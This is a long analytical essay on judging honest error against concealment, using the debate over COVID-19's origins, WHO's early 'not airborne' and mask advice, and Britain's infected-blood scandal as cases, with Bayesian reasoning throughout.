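Supporters of the leak theory note that a bat-related coronavirus set off a pandemic in Wuhan, the home of China's best-known coronavirus laboratory, and they find a single accident simpler than a coincidence. A 2023 editorial in The Washington Times held that reason favoured "the most plausible" account, a leak, and also cited China's refusal to take responsibility. Snopes' *The 'Occam's Razor Argument' Has Not Shifted* had rejected this reasoning in 2021, although it called the laboratory's location the central undisputed piece of evidence for a leak. It objected that a leak requires further assumptions. The closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2 across the whole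 genome was then a bat virus that the laboratory had found. But the two viruses had been evolving separately for 20 to 50 years, and nobody had shown that the laboratory ever held the bat virus in live form. A leak must therefore have involved some other virus, which the laboratory held and has never disclosed.

Each side counts the other's assumptions more carefully than its own. People who favour spillover list the steps in a laboratory accident but tend to pass over the fact that the outbreak began in the same city as the institute, and that nobody has found an infected animal at the market. People who favour an accident treat the city as decisive but say much less about the undisclosed virus their account requires, or about why the first known cluster appeared at a market selling wild animals rather than among the institute's staff. Counting awkward coincidences therefore doesn't favour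 either explanation, since each requires one, the city for spillover and the market for an accident.

### Four claims that people run together

The phrase "lab leak" covers claims with very different probabilities, and people often treat an accusation of a cover-up as part of the same claim.

| Claim | What it asserts | Does it need people acting in secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | An animal infected somebody in the ordinary course of farming, hunting or trade | No |
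| Accidental release | A researcher caught the virus in the course of research and passed it on | Not for the accident itself |
| Engineering as a weapon | Scientists made the virus in order to do harm | Yes, from the beginning |
| Concealment | Officials withheld or suppressed information about the outbreak | Yes |

Under the neutral definition, the claim that the virus was released by accident becomes a conspiracy theory only when someone adds that the people responsible know and are keeping quiet. Casadevall and colleagues admit that in mid-2020 they too saw a laboratory origin as close to a conspiracy theory, because most talk of it then concerned a deliberately engineered virus. Scientists became more willing to discuss an accident once they had separated it from the idea of deliberate engineering.

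The weapon theory is the weakest. Grimes argues that a weapon has to be aimable, and that this virus harmed every country that anyone has accused of making it. American officials who now blame the institute don't support the theory either. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) contains the phrase "unintentional lab leak".

An accident could have involved a natural virus that researchers had collected or one that they had altered for peaceful purposes. The evidence against alteration is fairly good. The World Health Organization's advisory group found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation followed by a safety breach, according to allAfrica's *How Conspiracy Theories About Covid's Origins Are Hampering Our Ability to Prevent*. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, described research that found no peculiar changes in the virus before it reached people. Until then it had picked up mutations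 as other bat coronaviruses do, and the marked shift came only afterwards. This makes a long period of adaptation in a laboratory less likely, but has little bearing on whether a collected virus escaped unaltered.

Dividing the possibilities finely can also mislead. In May 2020, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, placed "equal weight" on three scenarios: natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus, and the accidental release of an altered one. That gives a laboratory origin a probability of 67 percent. Casadevall and colleagues list four possibilities: infection through an intermediate animal, infection straight from a bat, infection of a researcher in the field, and an accident in the laboratory. Equal weight on those four gives a research-related origin a probability of 50 percent, a change that comes from dividing the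 possibilities differently. Anthony Fauci, who then headed the American institute for infectious diseases, wrote in a diary that two alternatives can both be possible without being equally probable. Senator Rand Paul released the diary in July 2026, and Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026) quotes the passage.

### Why concealment settles so little

Chinese officials did hide information about the outbreak. Snopes, while arguing against a lab leak, describes weeks in which the authorities suppressed information before rumours of a new SARS outbreak got out on 30 December 2019. Bannan (2026), in *Assessing the Origin of the COVID19 Pandemic Is Still Important*, points out that police in Wuhan suppressed exchanges between doctors, which hampered contact tracing. In a June 2025 statement, WHO (2025) said China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences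 from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

Chinese officials' withholding of information is weaker evidence of a laboratory accident than many people think, because they would very likely have done much the same if the virus had come from the market. A second epidemic from the wildlife trade, 17 years after the first, would have embarrassed a government that had promised to control that trade. Officials also hid the scale of the SARS outbreak in early 2003, and that virus came from animals. Suppose that officials would withhold information 95 percent of the time after an accident and 80 percent after a spillover. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 54 percent.

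The withheld material is relevant to both explanations, since the market records would bear on spillover and the laboratory records on an accident. Officials may not know what the material would show. ODNI's *Declassified Assessment on COVID 19 Origins* (2021) attributes China's obstruction partly to its government's "own uncertainty about where an investigation could lead". A ministry that fears there was an accident, without knowing of one, has enough reason to keep foreign investigators out.

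Some kinds of concealment would help distinguish a laboratory accident from a natural origin. If officials had sealed the institute's records in November 2019, before any outsider had heard of the disease, that would be hard to explain unless they knew of an accident. Nobody has produced evidence of anything like this. The same American analysts described the institute's conduct in early 2020 as a strong sign that its staff did not know about the virus beforehand, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*. They also noted that the institute collected eight other coronaviruses from one mine in 2015 and did not fully disclose them until 2021. The delay is a reason to doubt that outsiders know everything the institute held, but it is not evidence that the institute held SARS-CoV-2.

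The same reasoning applies to American officials. Fauci's agency had supported research on bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan, so he had reasons to be defensive whether or not that research caused anything. *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* (Anderson, 2026) reports that, on his lawyers' advice, Fauci invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 100 times at a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026. A lawyer would give that advice to a client facing possible prosecution wherever the virus had come from.

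Secrecy also weakens the evidence against an accident. Casadevall and colleagues reason that if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, somebody would almost certainly know, because scientists would have discussed the work before anyone had a reason to hide it. The argument is less persuasive for a field worker with a mild infection, and people who did know may be unable to speak. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 and thought a leak extremely unlikely, but it did not have free access to the institute or its records. If such a visit had a one in ten chance of exposing a real accident, finding nothing should shift the odds against an accident by a factor of only 1.1.

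### Replacing the count with probabilities

Fairfield and Charman, in *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms*, recommend separating the prior odds, which come from earlier epidemics, from the weight of the evidence about this virus. The prior odds are rough. By one count, six coronaviruses turned up in people in about twenty years, nearly all without a pandemic. Estimates of the yearly chance of a spillover that starts a pandemic have ranged from about 1.5 to 5 percent. People have also been infected in laboratories, including workers who caught SARS after the outbreak had ended. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave 0.2 percent a year as the usual estimate of the leak rate, and said the judges in a public debate had used about 2 percent. A blog comment is a weak source, but better numbers are hard to find because nobody keeps a complete record of laboratory infections.

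These figures seem to favour spillover, but they don't account for where the outbreak began. A spillover can surface almost anywhere, while an accident at the Wuhan institute would probably surface in Wuhan. Grimes is right that scientists make up a tiny share of the people who come into contact with bats and other wild animals, and the American analysts of 2021 also thought a hunter, farmer or merchant was more likely to be the first victim than a researcher collecting specimens. But suppose that one in 1,000 dangerous infections is in a researcher from Wuhan, who always starts the outbreak at home, and that one in 100 of the other 999 first takes hold there. Then among outbreaks that begin in Wuhan, the odds against the researcher being the source are about 10 to 1 instead of 999 to 1, so the location removes most of spillover's advantage but doesn't reverse it.

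The comparison therefore depends partly on how surprising an outbreak in Wuhan would be if the virus spilled over from animals. Fewer than one in a hundred Chinese people live there, and some of the closest related viruses came from bats roughly 1,000 miles away, as The Standard reported in 2026. Joel Wertheim, who co-wrote a 2025 study of how these viruses move, said that the distance closely resembled that in the emergence of SARS in 2002 (quoted in The Nightly's *Origin story of COVID virus rewritten, challenging lab leak theory*). The SARS precedent explains how a virus could reach a city far from its bats, perhaps through the animal trade. It doesn't explain why the city was Wuhan, although a large, well-connected city with wildlife on sale is a likelier place for an outbreak than its share of the population suggests.

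Two papers in Science in 2022 mapped the homes of the earliest known patients and found that they clustered around the market. The researchers argued that if the outbreak had begun at the institute, cases would have spread out from there. A 2024 study in Cell showed that the virus and animals susceptible to it had been present in the same part of the market. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey, who worked on all three papers, put the chance of such a coincidence, if there had been a leak, at "1 in 10,000", according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026). This is not the probability that a leak happened. Worobey can't fairly be called a partisan from the start, since in May 2021 he signed a public letter asking for both possibilities to be investigated.

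The physicist Michael Weissman disputes the mapping in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (2026), where he contends that several lines of evidence point to an earlier introduction somewhere else. One problem he raises is collider stratification bias, which arises when either of two separate factors can bring a case into a data set. Suppose doctors found early patients because the patients had either been to the market or lived near it. Patients with no connection to the market would then be on the list mainly because they lived nearby, so they would cluster around it on a map even if they had caught the virus on the other side of the city.

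Whether doctors in Wuhan in December 2019 skewed their searches enough to produce the whole cluster of cases around the market is a factual question, and the early case records that might answer it are in China. The Cell study avoids this problem because it does not depend on how doctors found patients, but an infected stallholder could also have left the virus beside the cages.

### The Rootclaim debate

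In 2024 a debate with a wager of $100,000 a side tested these numbers. The entrepreneur Saar Wilf had used Rootclaim, his method for applying Bayes' theorem to disputed questions, to conclude that a laboratory leak was much more likely. His opponent, Peter Miller, argued for spillover. Scott Alexander recounts the debate in *Practically-A-Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In each of three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the second session, on viral genetics. Two judges with scientific training, each paid $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, decided in Miller's favor.

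Wilf disputed the reasoning. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), he explained that he had deliberately avoided extreme probabilities to be fair to the other side, while Miller had not. When the judges could not decide between two figures, they settled on something like an average, and the extreme figure pulled it towards spillover. Alexander had at first made fun of some of Miller's most extreme odds, but he corrected himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, saying that Miller had never meant them seriously.

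Most of the gap comes from the estimated chance that an outbreak caused by a leak would first be detected at the market. Wilf put it at between 0.4 and 4 percent early in the debate and later raised it to 10 percent. Calculations that favoured spillover used figures between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 10,000. Wilf also counted the lack of an infected animal as evidence for a leak, at 4 to 1, and the lack of documented infections among wild-animal vendors, at 6.6 to 1. The other calculations gave these no weight. Overall, the market evidence slightly favoured a leak on Wilf's figures, by 2.6 to 1, and favoured spillover by thousands to one on the others.

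Alexander's calculation gave odds of 17 to 1 for the market. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Weissman pointed out that this result depended entirely on the factor of 5,000 that Alexander assigned to the first known cases at the market and an early case of a second strain nearby. Dividing 5,000 by 17 gives 294, so everything else in the calculation favoured a leak by about 294 to 1. The table changes only the factor of 5,000 in Alexander's calculation.

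| Factor given to the early market cases | Resulting odds |
|---|---|
| 5,000 (Alexander) | 17 to 1 for spillover |
| 1,000 | 3.4 to 1 for spillover |
| 294 | Even |
| 100 | 2.9 to 1 for a leak |
| 10 (close to Wilf's later figure) | 29 to 1 for a leak |

Wilf's complaint about averaging is partly right. Averaging 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 on a logarithmic scale gives about 1 in 316, which would have left Alexander at nearly even odds. A plain average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 20, and with that figure Wilf would have won comfortably. Neither method is well justified when the two sides disagree about what happened in the hospitals.

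A better reason to be wary of very small probabilities is that a figure such as 1 in 10,000 assumes the case data are sound. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the data are badly skewed towards the market, and that if they are, a leak would have had an even chance of producing the same pattern. The probability of the pattern after a leak is then about 1 in 40, however small the figure from the mapping. The same discount applies to the evidence for a leak. The 294 depends on guesses about how often laboratories leak and how surprising it is that the outbreak began in Wuhan. It also depends on whether the institute held a virus that could start a pandemic, and there is no direct evidence that it did. Discounting only the market evidence leads to unjustified confidence in a leak.

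Careful Bayesians can disagree even about which origin the market evidence supports. *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, a working paper, ends with odds of 14,900 to 1 for a leak. The statistics blog post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) lists the four factors behind that number: 2.3 for an outbreak in China, 20 for Wuhan, 27 for the pattern of cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern among the market's vendors. The last two together favour a leak by 324 to 1. Worobey, by contrast, considers the locations of early cases some of the best evidence ever gathered for an animal origin.

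The working paper also compares only two hypotheses, a leak of an altered virus and the transmission of a natural one from a wild mammal. It leaves out the escape of an unaltered virus, which Grimes considers the most credible kind of leak. The 14,900 is a likelihood ratio, so readers still have to multiply it by their prior odds. Someone who initially thought an altered virus was 1,000 times less likely than a spillover to start a pandemic would end up with odds of about 15 to 1 in favor of the leak.

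### What the official bodies have concluded

The most thorough review came from the WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, 27 experts who met 52 times and reported in June 2025. They judged that the weight of the available evidence suggested spillover, either directly from bats or through another animal. But they wrote that the origin would remain inconclusive until China met the requests for information or more data appeared, and the WHO's director-general said that every hypothesis had to remain under consideration. In February 2026, 23 members of the group published a comment in Nature, *COVID's origins* (2026), on what researchers do and don't know. Virologists who study pandemic origins are generally more definite, and call the evidence for an animal source overwhelming.

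American intelligence agencies disagree about the virus's origin. In June 2023 the National Intelligence Council and four agencies thought natural exposure to an infected animal most likely (The Washington Times, 2023). The FBI favoured a laboratory origin, as did the Energy Department, with low confidence. Energy Department analysts working from the same evidence disagreed sharply about one genetic feature of the virus, and one of them called a colleague's memo "either a large mistake or disingenuous" (U.S. Right to Know's *Energy Department's lab-leak pivot likely not driven by new intelligence, records suggest*).

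In January 2025 the CIA, previously undecided, judged a research-related origin more likely, also with low confidence, and said that both origins remained plausible. Grimes dismissed this as the result of a political appointment. The appointment explains the timing of the announcement, but the outgoing director had ordered the review under President Biden, according to CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The analysts had no new intelligence and had re-examined what they already had, so their change of mind mainly shows that the agency found the evidence finely balanced. Agreement among several agencies does not count as several pieces of evidence if they have all read the same reports.

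The White House went much further when it replaced government pages about COVID-19 with one titled *Lab Leak* (2025), and the director of the National Institutes of Health has called a laboratory origin "certain". A leak is now the official account in the United States, while China's official account is that a leak is extremely unlikely. Using the razor to side with officials therefore gives different answers in the two countries.

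On 18 June 2026 ODNI released 67 documents, nearly 400 pages. In the accompanying statement, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, ODNI accuses Fauci of working with intelligence officials to suppress the truth about a leak. The documents support much less than that. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*, they include the Livermore report, whose analysts found that the conditions for an accident had existed at the institute but did not conclude that one had happened. They also show that officials considered Fauci as an outside reviewer in 2021 and decided against it because people would see a conflict of interest. In September 2020, when a Chinese virologist claimed to have proof that scientists had made the virus, one analyst thought some of the science looked credible at first sight and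 another called the paper nonsense.

These emails read like an argument among people who did not know the answer. That is some evidence against a settled plan to suppress one theory, although officials chose which emails to release. James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on ODNI's review of the origin question, told the Senate in May 2026 that between 2021 and 2023 managers had altered or buried analysts' findings that favoured a leak. He acknowledged that he had found no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up, and a CIA spokesperson called his testimony political theatre. If Erdman is right, the public learned too late that some analysts favoured a leak, but those analysts' reasons would still need to be judged on their merits.

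ODNI still maintains that it cannot release more records. A retired CIA officer who helped to review the intelligence disputes this, saying that the reports remained readable after redaction (Kamb (2026), in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*). Further American papers might show how analysts reached their views, but the Rootclaim debate depended on the early patients' records, the market's animal suppliers and the institute's list of viruses, which are all in China.

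## Airborne spread and masks in 2020: official advice that was wrong

How COVID-19 spreads was an easier question than where it came from, because anyone with an outbreak to study could work on it. Researchers had an answer within two years, and the World Health Organization's (WHO's) initial answer was wrong. In *FACT CHECK* (2020), a graphic posted on social media on 28 March, WHO told the public that the virus was "NOT airborne". WHO said it spread in droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech that were "too heavy to hang in the air", so people should stay a metre apart and disinfect surfaces. In a press version a day later, *Coronavirus* (2020), WHO called the claim that the virus was airborne incorrect and asked readers to help stop misinformation.

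WHO was answering a rumour. According to Rappler, a Philippine news site, a graphic circulating on social media claimed that the virus stayed in the air for eight hours and that everyone had to wear a mask everywhere. The people sharing it were right that the virus spread through the air, but the eight-hour figure had no good support, since the best-known laboratory study had found the virus in airborne particles for up to three hours.

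### A working hypothesis from 1910

WHO gave its reasons in a technical paper, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), which sorted exhaled particles by size. It classed particles more than 5 to 10 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) as droplets, which it said infect people within about a metre. It said particles under 5 microns could float for long periods and infect people farther away, and it called only these "airborne". It accepted airborne spread of COVID-19 only during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient.

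*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the theory behind the 2020 advice to a 1910 book by Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island. For centuries people had blamed disease on bad air, but by Chapin's time researchers had shown that cholera, malaria and childbed fever spread in other ways. Chapin argued that most infection passed by touch or by spray at close quarters. He knew that germs floating in the air could also explain why people caught diseases from those near them, but he thought spray the better explanation. He also worried that people who believed in infected air would not bother to avoid contact. He concluded that doctors could discard airborne spread "as a working hypothesis". He had set the hypothesis aside for practical purposes without showing it was false,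 but his successors treated it as disproved.

Scientists held the theory of airborne spread to a higher standard of proof than the theory of droplet spread. To show that tuberculosis was airborne, a 1962 study by William Wells, Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years. About three animals a month caught the disease, while none did in a second group whose air had first passed under germ-killing ultraviolet light. Even so, most specialists did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s. Nobody asked for comparable proof of droplet spread, and a review published as the pandemic began found no direct evidence of infection by large droplets for any disease.

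In *How did we get here*, Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021) traced the 5-micron line back through the citations in WHO and CDC guidelines. The citations often led to Wells, who had studied the question with his wife Mildred in the 1930s, but he put the line at about 100 microns. Larger drops reach the floor before they dry, while smaller ones dry first and can float. Even in still air, a 5-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres. The mistake was large, as a drop 100 microns across has 8,000 times the mass of one 5 microns across. The number 5 seems to come from industrial hygiene, where researchers had found that only particles of 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest part of the lungs. Tuberculosis takes hold there, and in the 1960s it was the only important natural disease that doctors accepted as airborne. Randall and colleagues think that writers on infection then confused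 the size that gets deep into the lungs with the size that stays in the air. This is an inference, because they found no text in which anyone makes the mistake outright.

The evidence for the one-metre rule is equally weak. In the 1890s researchers in Carl Flügge's laboratory in Germany had volunteers rinse their mouths with harmless bacteria, and found colonies growing 2 metres from people who spoke, 4 metres from people who coughed and 9 metres from people who sneezed. In a later experiment a speaker gargled with bacteria and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and some colonies grew more than 21 metres away. In the 1940s scientists began to photograph sneezes, but their pictures covered only a metre or two and missed the smallest particles. Randall and colleagues believe this helped focus attention on short distances.

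### Why droplets looked simpler

People mostly catch COVID-19 from someone close to them. Heavy droplets that fall within a metre or two explain this directly, so an official seems to have no need to assume that floating particles also spread the virus. Chapin reasoned this way in 1910, and Jimenez and colleagues find the same reasoning at WHO in March 2020.

But fine particles would produce the same pattern. They leave the mouth in a concentrated cloud and thin out as they mix with the air of the room, much as cigarette smoke does, so the person standing nearest breathes in the most. Alexander Langmuir, the first head of epidemiology at the CDC, missed this when he and his collaborators studied military barracks. Illness fell when they reduced the crowding, and Langmuir counted this as evidence for droplets because he had assumed that spacing people out would make no difference to an airborne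 disease.

Invented figures show how much the conclusion depends on that assumption. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds between droplets and fine particles, and sees a 90 percent chance that cases would be concentrated at close range if droplets were responsible, but a 10 percent chance if fine particles were. The likelihood ratio is 9, so finding that pattern makes the investigator 90 percent sure of droplets. If the investigator allows for fine particles becoming diluted with distance, the 10 percent might rise to 85. The ratio would then be 1.06, and the probability of droplets would be 51 percent.

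WHO also cited a study of 75,465 cases in China in which nobody had reported airborne spread. But contact tracers could easily have missed it, because they mainly look at people who have been close to a patient, and a list of close contacts doesn't show whether a droplet or a fine particle infected someone.

The droplet theory also relied on assumptions that protected it from contrary evidence. After smallpox spread through the air in a German hospital in 1970, the investigators admitted that they had all been "initially prejudiced" against that explanation, and experts then treated the outbreak as a unique exception. In its paper, WHO similarly allowed for airborne spread during a list of hospital procedures without raising the question of ordinary breathing and talking. Fine particles could explain infection both nearby and across a room, so by 2020 the droplet theory was arguably less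 simple than the airborne theory.

### The choir in Skagit County

To decide between the theories, researchers needed outbreaks in which the infected person had been near only a few of the people who fell ill. A rehearsal of the Skagit Valley Chorale in Washington State on 10 March 2020 came close to meeting that condition. *High SARS-CoV-2 Attack Rate Following Exposure at a Choir Practice* (Hamner, Dubbel and colleagues, 2020) reports the county's investigation, in which officials interviewed all 122 members. Sixty-one had attended the two-and-a-half-hour rehearsal, one of them with what seemed to be a cold. Of the other 60, 52 fell ill, 32 of them with a positive test. Two members died. Three of the 61 who stayed away fell ill.

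Hamner's team explained the outbreak mainly by the routes accepted at the time. The singers had sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so droplets and contaminated surfaces could have spread the virus. The team added that fine particles from singing might have contributed. Miller, Nazaroff and colleagues (2020), in *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 by inhalation of respiratory aerosol*, also used a seating chart and the members' answers to a questionnaire. The singer with the cold had touched neither the snacks nor the chairs and had talked very little to anyone. Nobody sat within three metres in front of that singer, where droplets would have landed. People fell ill in every quarter of the room, at rates from 43 to 87 percent. "Per Occam's razor", the team concluded, shared air was the most probable route. This is the form of the razor that Sober defends, because cases all over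 the room would be likely if the virus spread through shared air and very unlikely if it spread by droplets or surfaces.

The best-known objection is that symptoms came too soon for the choir rehearsal to be the cause, as Axon, Dingwall and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Skagit County choir COVID-19 outbreak*. New cases peaked on the third day after the rehearsal, whereas early data on travellers from Wuhan suggested an average of 6.4 days between infection and symptoms. Axon and colleagues calculate that the rehearsal accounts for at most four infections, and suppose that the other singers had caught the virus elsewhere.

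The early peak is odd, and more than one person in the room may have been infectious. But the calculation is faulty. It multiplies the number of people who fell ill on each day by the probability that someone infected at the rehearsal would fall ill on exactly that day. That probability never rises above about 16 percent, so the method could not have attributed more than about nine of the 52 cases to the rehearsal, however well the dates fitted. Also, if the singers had been catching the virus around the county, far more than three of the 61 members who stayed at home should have fallen ill. Axon and colleagues themselves find the case against droplets and surfaces persuasive.

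Outbreaks other than Skagit also point to airborne spread. *Analysis of two choir outbreaks acting in concert*, a study of two Berlin choirs, used genome sequencing to confirm that the singers in each had caught the same strain. In one choir 58 of the 65 members studied became cases, and in the other 10 of 42. The first choir had sung for longer in a smaller room, where the concentration of exhaled particles was about eight times as high. The volume of the room would not matter if the virus spread only in droplets that fall within a metre. *COVID-19: the case for aerosol transmission* describes an outbreak across three tables of a restaurant in China, up to 4.6 metres apart. All the cases sat within one loop of air that the air conditioning kept recirculating, and no other diner or waiter caught the virus.

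### How the wording changed

In July 2020, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, urging health agencies to recognise airborne spread. The agencies gradually revised their wording to do so over the next four years. Jimenez and colleagues describe the changes up to 2021.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | WHO accepts that airborne spread is possible but considers it unlikely |
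| September 2020 | The CDC accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the text three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO begins to promote ventilation, without explaining why |
| April 2021 | WHO calls spread through aerosols important, but avoids the word "airborne" |
| May 2021 | The CDC acknowledges that inhaling fine particles is important |
| December 2021 | WHO states on one web page that airborne spread matters at short and long range |
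| April 2024 | WHO proposes new terms that drop the old division |

Under the 2024 terms, as *An integrated airborne transmission risk assessment model for respiratory viruses* explains, "airborne" covers any infection by inhalation, at short or long range. Infection by particles that land directly on the eyes, nose or mouth has a separate name. More recent work on infection in hospitals, such as *Accounting for the long-distance transmission route*, assumes that these diseases travel through the air. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, told *Science* when she left in 2022 that she regretted not having called the virus airborne much earlier.

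### What officials said about masks

The advice on masks went wrong in a different way, because officials had a reason to discourage the public from buying them. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, wrote on Twitter, "STOP BUYING MASKS!" In the same message he said that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public and that communities would be at risk if health workers could not get them. On 8 March Anthony Fauci told the television programme 60 Minutes that "there's no reason to be walking around with a mask." On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings, and in June WHO advised people to wear fabric masks where they could not keep their distance.

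That June, Fauci explained the earlier advice by saying that masks had been "in very short supply". Critics took this as a confession that officials had told the public a useful lie. They had already noticed that Adams's message was awkward, because it was hard to see why nurses needed masks so badly if masks did nothing.

The official advice that masks helped health workers but were "not effective" for the public was less contradictory than it seems. A nurse who wears a fitted mask, after training, beside patients who are certainly infected can gain a lot from something that does little for a shopper. Officials also underestimated how many people spread the virus before they felt ill, which is the main reason for healthy people to cover their faces, and the droplet theory made masks seem unnecessary for anyone who could stay a metre or two away. "Not effective" was also closer to the truth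 than the later reversal made it seem. In a Danish trial in 2020, 1.8 percent of people told to wear surgical masks caught the virus, against 2.1 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. That trial measured only protection for the wearer. A much larger trial in Bangladesh also captured the protection of others, and villages where researchers promoted masks had about 9 percent fewer confirmed cases with symptoms.

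On 5 February 2020, Fauci wrote privately to Sylvia Burwell, a former US health secretary who had asked him about travel, that a typical drugstore mask was "not really effective in keeping out virus". News organisations obtained the email in 2021 under freedom-of-information law. If he had believed that masks worked and been hiding it to protect supplies, he would have had little reason to mislead a former colleague about a single trip, so the email makes a planned lie on his part unlikely. It doesn't clear Adams or anyone else, or rule out that concern about supplies affected how firmly officials spoke in public.

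Officials probably believed masks would do the public little good, and the shortage probably led them to state this weak belief as a certainty. They could have truthfully said that masks might help a little but that hospitals needed them more, which would also have given people a reason not to buy them.

### Was "not airborne" an honest error?

Officials also had motives here. Jimenez and colleagues list the cost of better masks for health workers and of ventilating public buildings, fear of legal and labour disputes, and embarrassment at having called a true claim misinformation. They quote an adviser to one government who said privately that officials needed a way to "save face". Several of these critics, including Morawska, had spent 2020 arguing with WHO, so they are not neutral judges of its motives. Yet they mainly blame a century-old mistake that the people in charge had learned as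 students and were slow to give up, and they do not allege a plot. Randall and colleagues add that WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne disease.

WHO had respectable reasons for its position in March 2020. The laboratory study had used a machine to make the airborne particles. Traces of the virus's genetic material in hospital air did not prove that live virus was there, and some hospitals had looked for traces and found none. WHO said all this in its paper and promised to revise its advice. The graphic is harder to defend, because it presented a cautious reading of thin evidence as a "FACT" and labelled dissent as misinformation.

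The WHO's conduct a year later is harder to excuse. In 2021 a senior WHO official told an interviewer that "the reason we're promoting ventilation is that this virus can be airborne", and also that the organisation avoided the word. By then at least some people there believed the virus could be airborne but were reluctant to say so plainly to the public. That is a small step from honest error towards concealment, although the official was not hiding much, since they explained the policy to a reporter.

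### What an honest error looks like from outside

People outside WHO have not needed its internal files to judge whether it was suppressing the idea of airborne spread, because several relevant facts were public at the time. First, institutions disagreed openly. WHO's own paper of 29 March reported that the CDC and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients, and an organization trying to suppress an idea does not usually direct people to the authorities that act on it.

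WHO also had no private data that contradicted its advice. The critics built their case from published experiments and from outbreaks that local investigators had reported, and WHO named the main laboratory study and gave its reasons for discounting it. Lea Hamner led the Skagit investigation, and her report had leaned towards droplets. She later changed her mind publicly, calling the outbreak "one of the first strong pieces of evidence" for airborne spread in GBH's *After its superspreader rehearsal a community choir struggles to sing together again* (2021).

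WHO and the CDC gave the public much the same mistaken advice. Both had learned how diseases spread from Chapin's successors, which is enough to explain the similarity without coordination.

Slow correction is the least useful of these signs, because officials who have made an honest mistake delay admitting it out of embarrassment, just as officials covering one up do. The important sign is whether the official position moves towards the evidence as it comes in, without a leak or a court forcing the change. WHO's position did, though far too slowly, and the organisation rarely drew attention to the changes.

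All these signs depend on outsiders having access to the evidence. Any laboratory could test whether the virus stayed in the air, and any health department could trace an outbreak in a choir. When an institution holds the only records of its own mistake, nobody else has the evidence to dispute its account, and an honest error can look the same as a hidden one for years.

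## Infected blood in Britain: an error that was then concealed

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, doctors in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gave tens of thousands of patients blood or blood products that carried HIV, hepatitis C or other viruses. For decades, the health department held many of the records that could have shown its part in the disaster. Ministers maintained that nobody could have done better, while patients and their families said officials were hiding the truth. In May 2024 a public inquiry concluded that the truth had been hidden, but it did not find a plot.

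### How the viruses reached patients

Many of the patients had haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which the blood lacks a protein it needs to clot. In the 1970s doctors increasingly treated it with concentrates of the missing protein, usually factor VIII. Manufacturers made these by pooling plasma, the liquid part of blood, from many donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. England and Wales never made enough concentrate, so the NHS bought much of the rest from American companies that paid their donors, some of whom were prisoners. An older product, cryoprecipitate, came from far fewer donors and carried less risk. Other patients caught the viruses from ordinary transfusions, often after childbirth or surgery.

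The best estimates of the harm are in the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024), by the inquiry's chairman, the former judge Sir Brian Langstaff.

| Patients | Number infected | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding disorders, HIV | About 1,250, including about 380 children | Three quarters have died |
| Bleeding disorders, hepatitis C without HIV | 2,400 to 5,000 | Developed chronic hepatitis C |
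| Transfusion, HIV | 80 to 100 | About 85 percent have died |
| Transfusion, hepatitis C, 1970–1991 | About 26,800 | About 22,000 became chronically infected, of whom 2,700 were alive at the end of 2019 |

Langstaff attributes more than 3,000 deaths to the infections. Most of the transfusion patients who have died since then died of other causes.

### "The best treatment available"

The official account developed while haemophilia patients with HIV were suing the government. In June 1989 an official, Charles Dobson, wrote to ministers that the government had acted as fast as the best expert opinion of the time allowed. That November the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told a group of MPs that the patients "had been given the best treatment available". This became a "line to take", wording that officials prepare for ministers. Langstaff found no factual basis for the claim, and no such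 advice from the government's chief medical officer. By 1995 ministers were also applying it to people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, whose treatment had been quite different.

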